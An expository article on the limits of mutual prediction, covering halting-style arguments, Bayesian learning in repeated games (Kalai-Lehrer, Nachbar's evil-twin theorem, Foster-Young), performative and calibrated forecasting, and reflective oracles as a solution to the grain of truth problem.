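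Like the halting theorem, this rules out only a single tester that is right about all programs, and it doesn't make any particular program unpredictable. Program 5,012 either halts on input 7 or doesn't, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the correct answer. We may be unable to prove which. For instance, a consistent system can't prove that a program searching for contradictions in that system will run forever.

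Restricting the programs can also make a question decidable. A program that receives no further input and has only 1,024 possible states, counting its place in the instructions, must either halt within 1,024 steps or repeat a state and run forever. Programs that use only loops with a fixed number of repetitions always halt, but there is still no general method for deciding whether such a program always returns 0.

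Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length. And programmers can write a program and its proof together, instead of looking for a proof about an arbitrary program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification, assuming the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

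A tester can also avoid errors by sometimes declining to answer. But the computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan prove that if an AI system never makes a false claim, and people are entitled to assume this, there are problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system can't.

A program like the one in the proof of the halting theorem shows how this can happen. It asks the system whether it will halt, then does the opposite of what the system answers. If the system declines to answer, the program halts. Either definite answer would be false, so an accurate system must decline, and the program halts. A person who assumes that the system is accurate can conclude that the program halts, but the system can't give that answer without making it false. As with Lucas's argument, another machine given the same assumption could also answer correctly, and a person would face the same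 limit as the system if the program consulted them instead.

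## Can two learners learn to predict each other?

Two learners can learn to predict each other if each starts with beliefs that give some probability to what the other will do. This condition is hard to meet because a learner that responds as well as possible to a whole range of opponents usually has to be more complicated than any of them. Two such learners can therefore each fall outside the range that the other considered.

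### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins otherwise.

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff, given what the other player does. Suppose that neither player randomises and that each correctly predicts the other's choice. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser could have won by switching sides and is not playing a best response. Both can predict accurately and play best responses only if each chooses by tossing a fair coin. Each then knows the odds of the other's choice but not the choice itself, and no strategy wins more than half the time. These strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another.

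A player with the text of the other's program could run it and choose the winning side. But if both players do this, each simulation starts another and neither player ever chooses, as with the simulating programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley would expect Vizzini to think. FairBots avoid a similar regress by searching for proofs, but they seek an outcome that suits both players, and matching pennies has none.

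In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore warned that a perfectly rational player might face problems like those raised by the halting problem and Gödel's theorems. He treated a player as a decision procedure that receives a description of the opponent's procedure and returns a choice. A perfectly rational procedure would return a best response in every game against every opponent. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) outlines the argument and cites Luca Anderlini (1990) on the same difficulty.

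No procedure can do this in matching pennies. If the players can't randomise, two perfectly rational procedures would both have to win, but only one player can. Nachbar notes that a similar result holds if the players can randomise. To see why for computable players, let D be any program for the matcher that always returns a probability of choosing heads. By the recursion theorem, a mismatcher can run D on the mismatcher's own text and choose the side that D is less likely to choose, or tails if both are equally likely. D's best response is to choose the same side as this mismatcher with certainty, but D chooses that side with probability at most 1/2.

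The problem can also arise in games where the players' interests agree. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or right side of a road, and both want only to choose the same side. It is an equilibrium for both to choose left or for both to choose right. But a perfectly rational procedure would also need a best response to a perverse driver who works out which side the procedure will choose and then chooses the other.

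David Canning showed in 1992 that in many such games the players can avoid this by considering only a limited set of procedures. If the opponent's procedure is in the set, the player's best choice is in the set too. For instance, one set might contain drivers who keep left when they meet each other, and another might contain drivers who keep right. Canning emphasised that the choice of set already includes a rule for selecting an equilibrium, so the result does not explain how rational players would come to share that rule.

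### A grain of truth

Most players cannot read each other's programs and have to learn from experience. In a repeated game, they play the same game many times and see every past choice. A strategy specifies what to do after each possible history of choices. Each player starts with a prior belief, which assigns probabilities to the other's possible strategies, and updates it by Bayes's rule as the game goes on. The player chooses a best response to this belief, usually giving payoffs in later rounds less weight than those in earlier ones.

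In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that such players eventually predict each other accurately if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. From some point on, they play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Their beliefs are compatible if each player gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small, known as a grain of truth.

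The bound on Solomonoff's mixture helps explain why a grain of truth is enough. If a player gives the opponent's true strategy any positive probability, the bound limits the total extra loss from the player's predictions, so bad predictions must become rare. If both players predict accurately and respond as well as they can to their predictions, each responds well to what the other actually does.

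The players need to know only their own payoffs. They may never learn each other's full strategies, because if both always cooperate, neither finds out what the other would do after a defection. Nachbar writes that Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by constructing an equilibrium that leads to nearly the same play and fits the players' beliefs about the situations they never reach.

Kalai and Lehrer's example, which Wyeth and colleagues describe, is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As before, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose also that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

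The strategy "grim n" starts defecting in round n, or in the round after the opponent first defects if that is sooner, and never cooperates again. "Grim ∞" never defects first. Each player believes that the other is using one of these strategies.

Once someone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Before that, a player only has to choose when to start defecting. Waiting one more round loses 1 point now, whatever the opponent does. It gains 2 points in the next round if the opponent is still cooperating then, which are worth 1.8 points now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the opponent will cooperate in both rounds is above 1/1.8, or 5/9.

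Suppose a player gives grim ∞ a probability of 1/2, grim 1 a probability of 1/4, grim 2 a probability of 1/8, and so on. The chance that the opponent will cooperate in the first two rounds is 5/8, so the player cooperates. After one round of cooperation, the chance that the opponent will cooperate in the next two rounds rises to 3/4, and it keeps rising, so the player's best response is grim ∞. If another player is 90% sure that the opponent is using grim 3, that player's best response is grim 2, which starts to defect one round earlier.

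In both cases the best response is in the class, as it is for any other belief about these strategies. So if both players give every strategy in the class some probability, both beliefs contain a grain of truth. The players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

Leike and colleagues point out that adding a single strategy, tit-for-tat, destroys this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous choice. Suppose that a player thinks there is a 4/5 chance that the opponent is using grim 3 and a 1/5 chance that it is using tit-for-tat. No strategy in the enlarged class has an expected total above 12.9 points. But the player could do this:

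1. Cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2, just before grim 3 would.
2. Cooperate in round 3 as a test, and defect in round 4.
3. If the opponent cooperated in round 4, cooperate from then on, because it must be using tit-for-tat. Otherwise, defect from then on.

This plan has an expected total of about 13.3 points, so the best response is outside the class. If the class also included this plan, a player would have to consider opponents who run such tests, and the best response to them might be outside the class too.

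### Why open-minded beliefs are not enough

Nachbar uses repeated matching pennies to examine whether players can satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition just by giving some probability to a range of opponent strategies. Each player believes that the other will always choose heads, always choose tails, or toss a fair coin in every round, and gives all three strategies some probability. If the opponent uses one of them, the player will learn to predict it.

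However, none of the three is a best response to this belief, because none uses what the player learns. One best response for the matcher is to choose either side in round 1 and then stick to whatever the opponent chose in that round. Similarly, the mismatcher can stick to the opposite of the matcher's round 1 choice.

Suppose the matcher starts with heads and the mismatcher with tails. The matcher then switches to tails, the mismatcher stays with tails, and the matcher wins every later round. The mismatcher has seen heads once and then only tails. Of the three strategies, only coin tossing could have produced this, so the mismatcher is now certain that the matcher is tossing a coin. Every choice seems equally good against a coin, so the mismatcher has no reason to change. Whoever wins the first round loses every later round and never sees the pattern.

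The obvious remedy is to consider more strategies, but Nachbar proved that this can't solve the problem in general. Nachbar's published version (1997) states that in many repeated games, players with suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, strengthens the theorem. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

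| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learnability | If both players use strategies from the class, each learns to predict the other |
| Caution and symmetry | If the class includes a strategy, it also includes simple variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and these are available to both players |
| Purity | For every strategy that randomises, the class includes a deterministic one whose choices all have at least some fixed probability under the first |
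| Consistency | Each player has a best response, or nearly a best response, in the class |

In matching pennies, they conflict as follows:

1. By consistency, the class contains a best response for the matcher. If it randomises, purity provides a deterministic strategy s that makes only choices the first might have made. This is also a best response, because a player who maximises expected payoff randomises only between equally good options.
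2. By caution and symmetry, the class contains a strategy s′ for the mismatcher that performs the same calculation as s and then chooses the other side. Nachbar calls s′ the "evil twin" of s.
3. If the matcher used s against s′, it would lose every round. By learnability, it would come to predict the choices of s′.
4. It would then expect to go on losing, when it could win half the rounds by tossing a coin. So s is not a best response, which contradicts the first step.

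The evil twin does to s what the program q did to the predictor p in Putnam's argument. The theorem applies even if the matcher never meets s′, because s can be a best response only if the matcher is so sure s′ won't appear that it could never learn to predict s′.

A strategy can have an evil twin even when both players want the same outcome. In a game where both players win if their choices differ and both lose if they match, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy is an exact copy of it. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side have this problem. Nachbar's theorem covers many coordination games of this kind, as well as rock-paper-scissors, however much the players care about the future. If they care little enough about the future, it covers every game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. It doesn't cover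 the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is such an action.

Limiting the complexity of the strategies doesn't help. The class of all strategies that remember the last ten rounds satisfies caution and symmetry, and so does the class of all strategies that a program can carry out. In both cases, a best response to beliefs that make the whole class learnable exceeds the limit, and raising the limit makes the best response more complicated too. If the class contains every possible strategy, the best response is in it, but no player can learn to predict every strategy. Nachbar relates this to a result by the statistician Philip Dawid that, roughly, someone who considers a rich enough range of random processes predicts by a rule more complicated than any of them. Solomonoff's first mixture is an extreme example, because it is not among the computable measures it averages.

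The theorem also holds for players who randomise and settle for strategies that are nearly best. It shows that open-mindedness alone can't guarantee that players will learn to predict each other. Players who are sure to succeed must have excluded some simple variants of the strategies they consider, which amounts to a partial agreement before the game starts. But the theorem doesn't prove that players will fail. They succeed if they start in an equilibrium, and Nachbar says that failure may not be likely.

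It also casts doubt on the plausible principle that whatever would be best for me is something my opponent might do. Nachbar concludes that a strong version of this principle is paradoxical and that players can't avoid being somewhat naive about each other. In fictitious play, for example, each player treats the other as a coin with an unknown, fixed bias. In matching pennies, their choices split evenly between heads and tails in the long run, so the averages match the equilibrium, but typically neither player is choosing at random. In some games with more than two actions, play cycles in a way that is obvious to an outsider but that the players never notice.

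Learnability may also be a stronger requirement than necessary. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that players can converge to an equilibrium if they can learn to predict optimal play, even if they can't learn to predict every strategy in the class. This weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Weakening it seems reasonable, since Nachbar's proof requires the evil twin to be learnable even if no sensible opponent would use it. Wyeth and colleagues instead keep learnability and drop purity, by giving all the players a shared reflective oracle.

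### When players don't know each other's tastes

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle, which applies to any method of learning from observed play, whether or not the players use Bayes's rule. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are snacks. If both players choose heads, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, a milkshake. If they differ, the matcher buys the mismatcher a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

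Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. For both to predict well, at least one must randomise, because two deterministic players can't both predict correctly and play best responses. But a rational player randomises only if both choices have exactly the same expected value.

Let a cone be worth 1 to the matcher, a milkshake 1.02 and losing 0. If the matcher thinks the mismatcher will choose heads with probability p, choosing heads is worth p and choosing tails is worth 1.02(1 − p). These are equal only if p is 51/101, or about 0.505. If the matcher thinks p is 0.504, it always chooses tails, and if it thinks p is 0.506, it always chooses heads.

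The matcher's forecast is very unlikely to equal 51/101. The forecast depends on the matcher's initial beliefs and the choices so far, but not on how much the matcher likes milkshakes, because that reveals nothing about the mismatcher. Each round can go four ways, so after ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories and at most that many forecasts. Even across histories of every finite length, the possible forecasts can be put in a list, and each matches only one value of a milkshake. If that value is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it matches any forecast on the list is zero.

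The same reasoning applies to the mismatcher, so neither player ever randomises. In every round, at least one of them therefore makes a bad prediction. James Jordan had already used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that such short-sighted players can't learn an equilibrium that requires randomising.

Foster and Young extended the result to players who care about the future. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the available actions. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs before play begins, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their strategies don't come close to an equilibrium. It follows from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that the players' beliefs almost never contain a grain of truth. The extension is harder to prove because patient players can respond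 to each other's past choices without randomising, which may make them predictable for a while. The proof shows that if both players learned to predict well, there would have to be long stretches in which both randomised in every round, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero.

The result depends heavily on the players being perfectly rational. Suppose both players in the example toss fair coins. The matcher then wins about 0.505 points per round but could get 0.51 by always choosing tails. If the players ignore a difference of 0.005, they can keep tossing coins, and each can predict the other's odds exactly. A perfectly rational matcher would take the extra 0.005, which would give the mismatcher a pattern to exploit. Accepting small losses doesn't avoid Nachbar's theorem, which covers such players too. Wyeth and colleagues avoid Foster and Young's theorem in another way,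 because their setting doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers.

### Games between programs

In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) study repeated matching pennies between programs. Each player chooses one deterministic program at the start, possibly at random. In every round, the program sees only which earlier rounds it won and lost. A player's payoff is the long-run share of rounds won.

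If the programs must always halt, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever distribution the mismatcher draws its program from, some finite list of programs has a total probability of at least 99%. The matcher can store this list, copy the first program until it loses a round, copy the second until it loses again, and so on. Against any program on the list, it loses only finitely many rounds, so its expected share is at least 99%. The mismatcher can use the same method with the choices reversed. Since the two shares add up to 1, at least one player is getting half or less and would do better to switch. Tossing a coin in every round would give an equilibrium, but these players can toss coins only when choosing their programs.

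The result is very different if programs may run forever. Brand and Dowe count a program as choosing 1 if it halts and accepts, and as choosing 0 otherwise, even if it never halts. The matcher then has a single program that wins all but finitely many rounds against every opponent. This program counts its losses so far and runs the program whose number equals that count. If the mismatcher is using program 5,012, the matcher loses at most 5,012 rounds before it starts to copy that program. If program 5,012 runs forever, so does the matcher's copy, and both count as choosing 0.

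The mismatcher can't reverse this method, because it would have to halt and accept exactly when the other program runs forever. The universal program's list of partial functions avoided contradiction for the same reason. But these players are not computable in the ordinary sense, because someone has to record a 0 for a program that never answers, and no computable referee could always do that. Brand and Dowe show that a player who could see its own past choices could run any program in one round and find out in the next whether the program had halted.

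Franco Montagna and Daniel Osherson's *Learning to Coordinate* (1999) considers players who want to agree. In each round, both players choose 0 or 1, knowing all the earlier choices. They succeed if their choices match in every round from some point on. Even here, no computable player that always answers can succeed with every other such player, since one possible partner runs that player's program and makes the opposite choice.

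Montagna and Osherson also showed that no player of this kind is strictly better than another. Suppose player B could coordinate with everyone that player A can, and also with a player C that A can't. When playing with C, A and B must at some point choose differently, or they would get the same result. We can therefore build a partner that behaves like C until this difference reveals which one it is playing with. If the other player is A, the partner runs A's program and agrees with it from then on. If the other player is B, the partner runs B's program and always does the opposite. This partner coordinates with A but not with B, which contradicts the assumption.

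Another of their results resembles Canning's sets of drivers. There are two groups of players such that the members of each group can all coordinate with one another, but a player who can coordinate with everyone in one group can't coordinate with anyone in the other.

Random choices can help here, although they were little use against Putnam's argument. Case and four co-authors proved in *On Learning to Coordinate* (2005) that computable players who use a limited number of random bits, and need to succeed only with a certain probability, can coordinate with some classes of partners that no deterministic computable player can handle. They also showed that teams of deterministic players do not have exactly the same abilities as these randomized players.

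## Does randomising remove the contradiction?

Randomising can remove the contradiction, but stating a prediction as a probability is not always enough. Suppose a device has a green bulb and a red bulb, and before it acts it receives a forecast p of the probability that it will light the green one. If it then lights the green bulb with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.9 is wrong because the actual probability is 0.1, but a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

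A stricter device lights green whenever p is 1/2 or less, and red otherwise. No forecast is right, because a forecast of 1/2 or less makes green certain and anything higher makes it impossible. The probability of green jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2, the only value where the forecast and the outcome could have matched. A consistent forecast can exist if the device responds gradually, or if it cannot reliably detect whether p is exactly 1/2.

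### Published forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an influential forecast changes the economy it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the 1954 replies from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections. If someone publishes the forecast p, the outcome is R(p), where p and R(p) are both numbers from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps.

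Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis, the outcome on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The graph of R stays inside the square, so it starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If R is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

For example, suppose that a candidate would get 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support the underdog, so the candidate loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the published forecast is 56%, the candidate loses three points and gets 53%. If it is 54%, the candidate loses two points and gets 54%, as forecast.

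The theorem guarantees only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it, the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half as many voters react in the example, the correct forecast is 54.8%.

A pollster who doesn't know R could publish 56%, take a new poll, publish that result, and repeat. The forecasts would go 56, 53, 54.5, 53.75, and so on, approaching 54. But if the candidate lost two points for every point above 50%, the correct forecast would be 52%, and a pollster who started at 53% would go on to 50, 56 and 44, moving further from 52 each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a similar theorem, due to Juan Perdomo and colleagues, about models that a company keeps retraining on data the models have influenced. Under certain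 conditions, the models converge if their influence on the data is weak enough.

The assumption of continuity is also open to doubt. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's objection that social reactions are rarely continuous. A large electorate's reaction may be nearly continuous, since voters change their minds at different points and each one moves the total by a single vote. But the reaction of a single machine with one threshold jumps at that threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

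More than one forecast can also be correct. If voters prefer to back the winner, a forecast of victory and a forecast of defeat might both come true, so the forecaster helps to decide the election. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to choose whichever forecast makes the result most certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers procedures that avoid this incentive. The forecaster treats the current outcome as fixed, improves the forecast, observes the new outcome and repeats. The final forecast depends on the initial one, and the forecaster never compares one self-fulfilling forecast with another.

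### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster who faces a machine with a threshold can randomise instead. The result depends on a modest standard of success called calibration. Weather forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, about 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and so on. The calibration score is the average squared difference between each forecast p and the proportion of days with that forecast on which it rained, weighted by how often the forecaster used p. Calibration requires this score to approach 0.

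In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's example, it rains if the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. The frequency of rain on days with a given forecast then differs from that forecast by at least 1/2, so the score never falls below 1/4. This is Putnam's construction again, applied to the weaker standard of calibration.

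Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever happens. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. Nature may know the forecaster's method and all the past forecasts, but it must choose each outcome before the forecaster randomly draws the forecast for it.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. Nature can't make it rain after the lower forecast and stay dry after the higher one, so in the long run it rains about equally often after each. If it rains on half the days, both forecasts are within about one percentage point of the actual frequency. If it rains more often, the forecaster can move to a higher pair of forecasts.

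The short proof in Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Fix a long series of days, and let the forecaster choose only from the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1.
2. Suppose that Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. The expected calibration score would then be at most about 1/k.
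3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster can do equally well without the announcement by randomising in the right way.
4. So one random method keeps the expected score this low against every possible sequence. Making k larger brings the limit as close to 0 as the forecaster likes.

Randomising works only if the forecaster's draw stays secret until Nature has chosen the outcome. If the weather in Dawid's example could depend on the number drawn, the random method would fail too.

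A forecaster can also easily be calibrated without knowing much. If rainy and dry days alternate forever, a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated, and so is a perfect forecast of each day. Forecasts of 90% on rainy days and 10% on dry days are not calibrated, though they are much more informative than the constant 50%.

A stricter test would check separate groups of days, such as every second day or every day after rain. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that some randomised method passes every such check a program could carry out. But a forecaster who understands nothing about the weather can pass, because passing means only that the forecasts will eventually match past results. Kalai and Lehrer's players have the harder task of predicting accurately from some point onwards.

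*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that when forecasts influence what they predict, a calibrated forecaster can do as badly as possible by another measure. Suppose a device lights green with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Always announcing 1/2 is calibrated but makes each outcome a coin toss, whereas always announcing 1 is also calibrated and makes every outcome certain.

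### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) puts the randomness into the source of the predictions. It starts with two programs that play matching pennies by simulating each other, and so never choose. Giving both players an oracle, an idealised source of answers about which ordinary programs halt, would not help, because the players would no longer be ordinary programs and the oracle could not in general predict them.

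A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle. Each question names a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always outputs either 0 or 1, the rules are these:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

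Repeated calls are independent, so the same question can get different answers.

Now let T be a machine that tries to contradict the oracle. By the recursion theorem, T can ask about itself:

1. Ask whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2.
2. If the answer is yes, output 0.
3. If the answer is no, output 1.

Let a be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, so a would be 1 and T would never output 1. If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and T would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so a must be exactly 1/2 for every reflective oracle.

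A machine could test whether the oracle is randomising by repeating a question. Suppose V queries the oracle twice with the same question about itself, and outputs 0 only if both answers are yes. V then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a². By the same reasoning this must be 1/2, so the oracle must answer yes about 71% of the time. If V makes a hundred queries and outputs 0 only when every answer is yes, the figure rises to 99.3%. Two different answers would prove that the probability is exactly 1/2, but V isn't guaranteed to get them, which is enough to prevent a contradiction.

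The rules also cover machines that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, it switches from yes to no at a single value in between, such as 0.4. This divides the 0.2 probability of never stopping between the two outputs, so the oracle treats M as a machine that always stops.

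### Why reflective oracles exist

It isn't obvious that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all machines at once, since its answer about one machine may affect many others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can, using a fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani that Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions. In outline:

1. Take any table of guesses. It contains a chance of "yes" for every question and a chance of output 1 for every machine.
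2. Revise the chance for each question by the oracle's rules. If the table puts M's chance above p, change the chance of "yes" to 1. If it puts M's chance below p, change it to 0. If the two are equal, accept any value from 0 to 1.
3. Revise the chance for each machine by looking one step ahead. If the machine is about to toss a coin, average the chances for the two states it could reach. If it is about to consult the oracle, do the same but use the table's chance of "yes" as the weight.
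4. Look for a table that is one of its own acceptable revisions. Its chances of "yes" describe a reflective oracle.

Simon's theorem does not apply directly, because the revised chances jump at p. Kakutani's theorem allows a set of acceptable values in place of a single value, as long as each set includes everything between any two of its members and the sets fit together without gaps. For the machine T, the graph falls from 1 to 0 at the value 1/2. Accepting every value from 0 to 1 at that point joins the two parts with a vertical line, so the graph has no break and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

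The oracle is closely connected to John Nash's proof that games have equilibria, which also used Kakutani's theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a player who uses the oracle to compare two actions. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0. The player describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. The answer identifies the better action, and the oracle randomises only if the two are equally good.

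When such players meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and for each Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In matching pennies, each player tosses a fair coin. For the two drivers who want to choose the same side of the road, one oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random.

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could calculate the oracle's chance of answering yes to a question about the program's own output, then do the opposite without randomising. Because the program's output is certain, the oracle's answer would have to be certain too, and it would be wrong.

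But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their program lists all the questions. At stage k it gives each of the first k questions a chance of "yes" that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, and checks these chances by running the machines involved for k steps. It then looks for a finer set of chances that agrees closely enough with the old ones and passes the next check. If there is none, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has finitely many options, and the chances of a real reflective oracle, suitably rounded, would pass every check. The program therefore changes its choice at any given stage only finitely often, though it doesn't indicate which change is the last.

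### Strategies that include their own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. They fix one oracle and consider all the strategies that a program can carry out by tossing coins and consulting that oracle. This class includes every computable strategy, and a program can list it without determining which programs always halt, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of any program that may never answer. Every program on the list therefore gives a complete strategy.

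To represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent, give the i-th strategy πᵢ a positive weight w(i). The player needs a mixture ζ that satisfies, for every sequence x of the opponent's actions,

ζ(x) ≥ w(i)πᵢ(x).

A mixture with this property dominates the class. Its total loss exceeds that of πᵢ by at most −log₂ w(i) bits, by the same calculation as for Solomonoff's mixture. If the opponent uses πᵢ, the player will learn to predict it.

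The difficulty is showing that ζ itself belongs to the class. This is fairly simple if the weights are computable and add up to 1. But the priors in Solomonoff's tradition have weights that a program can only approximate from below. These weights bring back the problem with Levin's predictor, because the probability of the next action a is a ratio, ζ(xa)/ζ(x).

The oracle provides a way around this. A program can find a probability, even one of its own, to any accuracy by querying the oracle on whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The program for ζ obtains its own text, uses the oracle to find the probability it assigned to the past, and takes that as the denominator. It then only has to approximate the numerator from below. If the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, the oracle fills in the rest. Unlike program d, the program for ζ queries the oracle about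 its own text instead of running it.

The class contains both the players' beliefs and their best responses to those beliefs. A player who believes that each opponent follows ζ can compare the expected payoffs of any two actions by querying the oracle as described above. Exact ties, which help to make AIXI so hard to compute, cause no trouble here because the oracle may break them at random. So if every player reasons this way, each gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use.

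Meulemans and colleagues agree that this settles the problem for Bayesian agents that, like AIXI, treat their own actions as separate from the environment.

Leike and colleagues had already presented a solution in 2016, and two of the three authors also worked on the later paper, which corrects several points. The 2016 paper said that convergence in repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but it neither constructed the class of strategies that the theorem needs nor proved that its conditions hold. It also said that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, but a player only has to give some weight to what the others do and need not know why they do it. It described some probabilities as lower semicomputable with access to the oracle, which could mislead readers because the oracle's answers may themselves be random. The later paper also extends the definition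 of a reflective oracle to machines with more than two outputs.

### Known and unknown games

For known games, the new result completes Kalai and Lehrer's argument. The players repeat a computable game, know their own payoffs and see every past choice. Each expects the others to follow ζ and plays a best response. For any margin, however small, their play almost surely eventually comes close, and stays close, to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than that margin by switching strategies. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

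This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, so it never needs to randomise. But that response may lie outside the class. The players in the theorem use responses from inside the class, which randomise when the oracle breaks a tie.

Players who don't know the game can fail even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies or even that another player exists. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always chooses heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Both could do better, but neither tries anything else, because each starts with the kind of beliefs that can trap AIXI in a routine.

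The solution is to make the players explore by Thompson sampling. A player draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by how probable each now seems. It follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. Because it occasionally draws an unlikely hypothesis, the player has to test its beliefs.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
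|---|---|---|
| What players observe | All past choices | Their own actions, observations and rewards |
| How they choose | Best response to their beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| What they eventually achieve | Almost surely, play that stays close to an approximate equilibrium from some time on | A probability approaching 1 that each player's strategy is close to a best response |

The theorem for unknown games covers every computable game with finitely many players, actions and observations, including those that never repeat a situation. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable. But players may never learn what would have happened in situations they didn't reach, so they might respond badly if an accident put them in one.

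### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

This class has three of the four properties that Nachbar's theorem requires. It lacks purity because, for some randomising strategies in the class, there is no deterministic strategy in the class that makes only choices the randomising one might make.

Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a diagonal argument. Number the programs, and let the strategy π do the following in round t:

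1. Ask the oracle whether program t, given the history so far, outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2.
2. If the answer is yes, choose 0. If the answer is no, choose 1.

The strategy π is in the class. Any deterministic strategy in the class has some program number t. In round t, the oracle's answer about that program is certain, so π is certain to choose the other action. π therefore gives probability 0 to the deterministic strategy's choice, and purity fails.

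Nachbar's proof needed purity to replace a randomising best response with a deterministic one, so that an evil twin could predict every choice. Suppose instead that a matcher in matching pennies bases its choice on a random answer from the oracle. Its evil twin can ask the same question, but the oracle answers each call independently, so the twin may get a different answer. The twin can copy the matcher's odds but can't predict its choice. If those odds are even, the twin wins no more than half the rounds on average.

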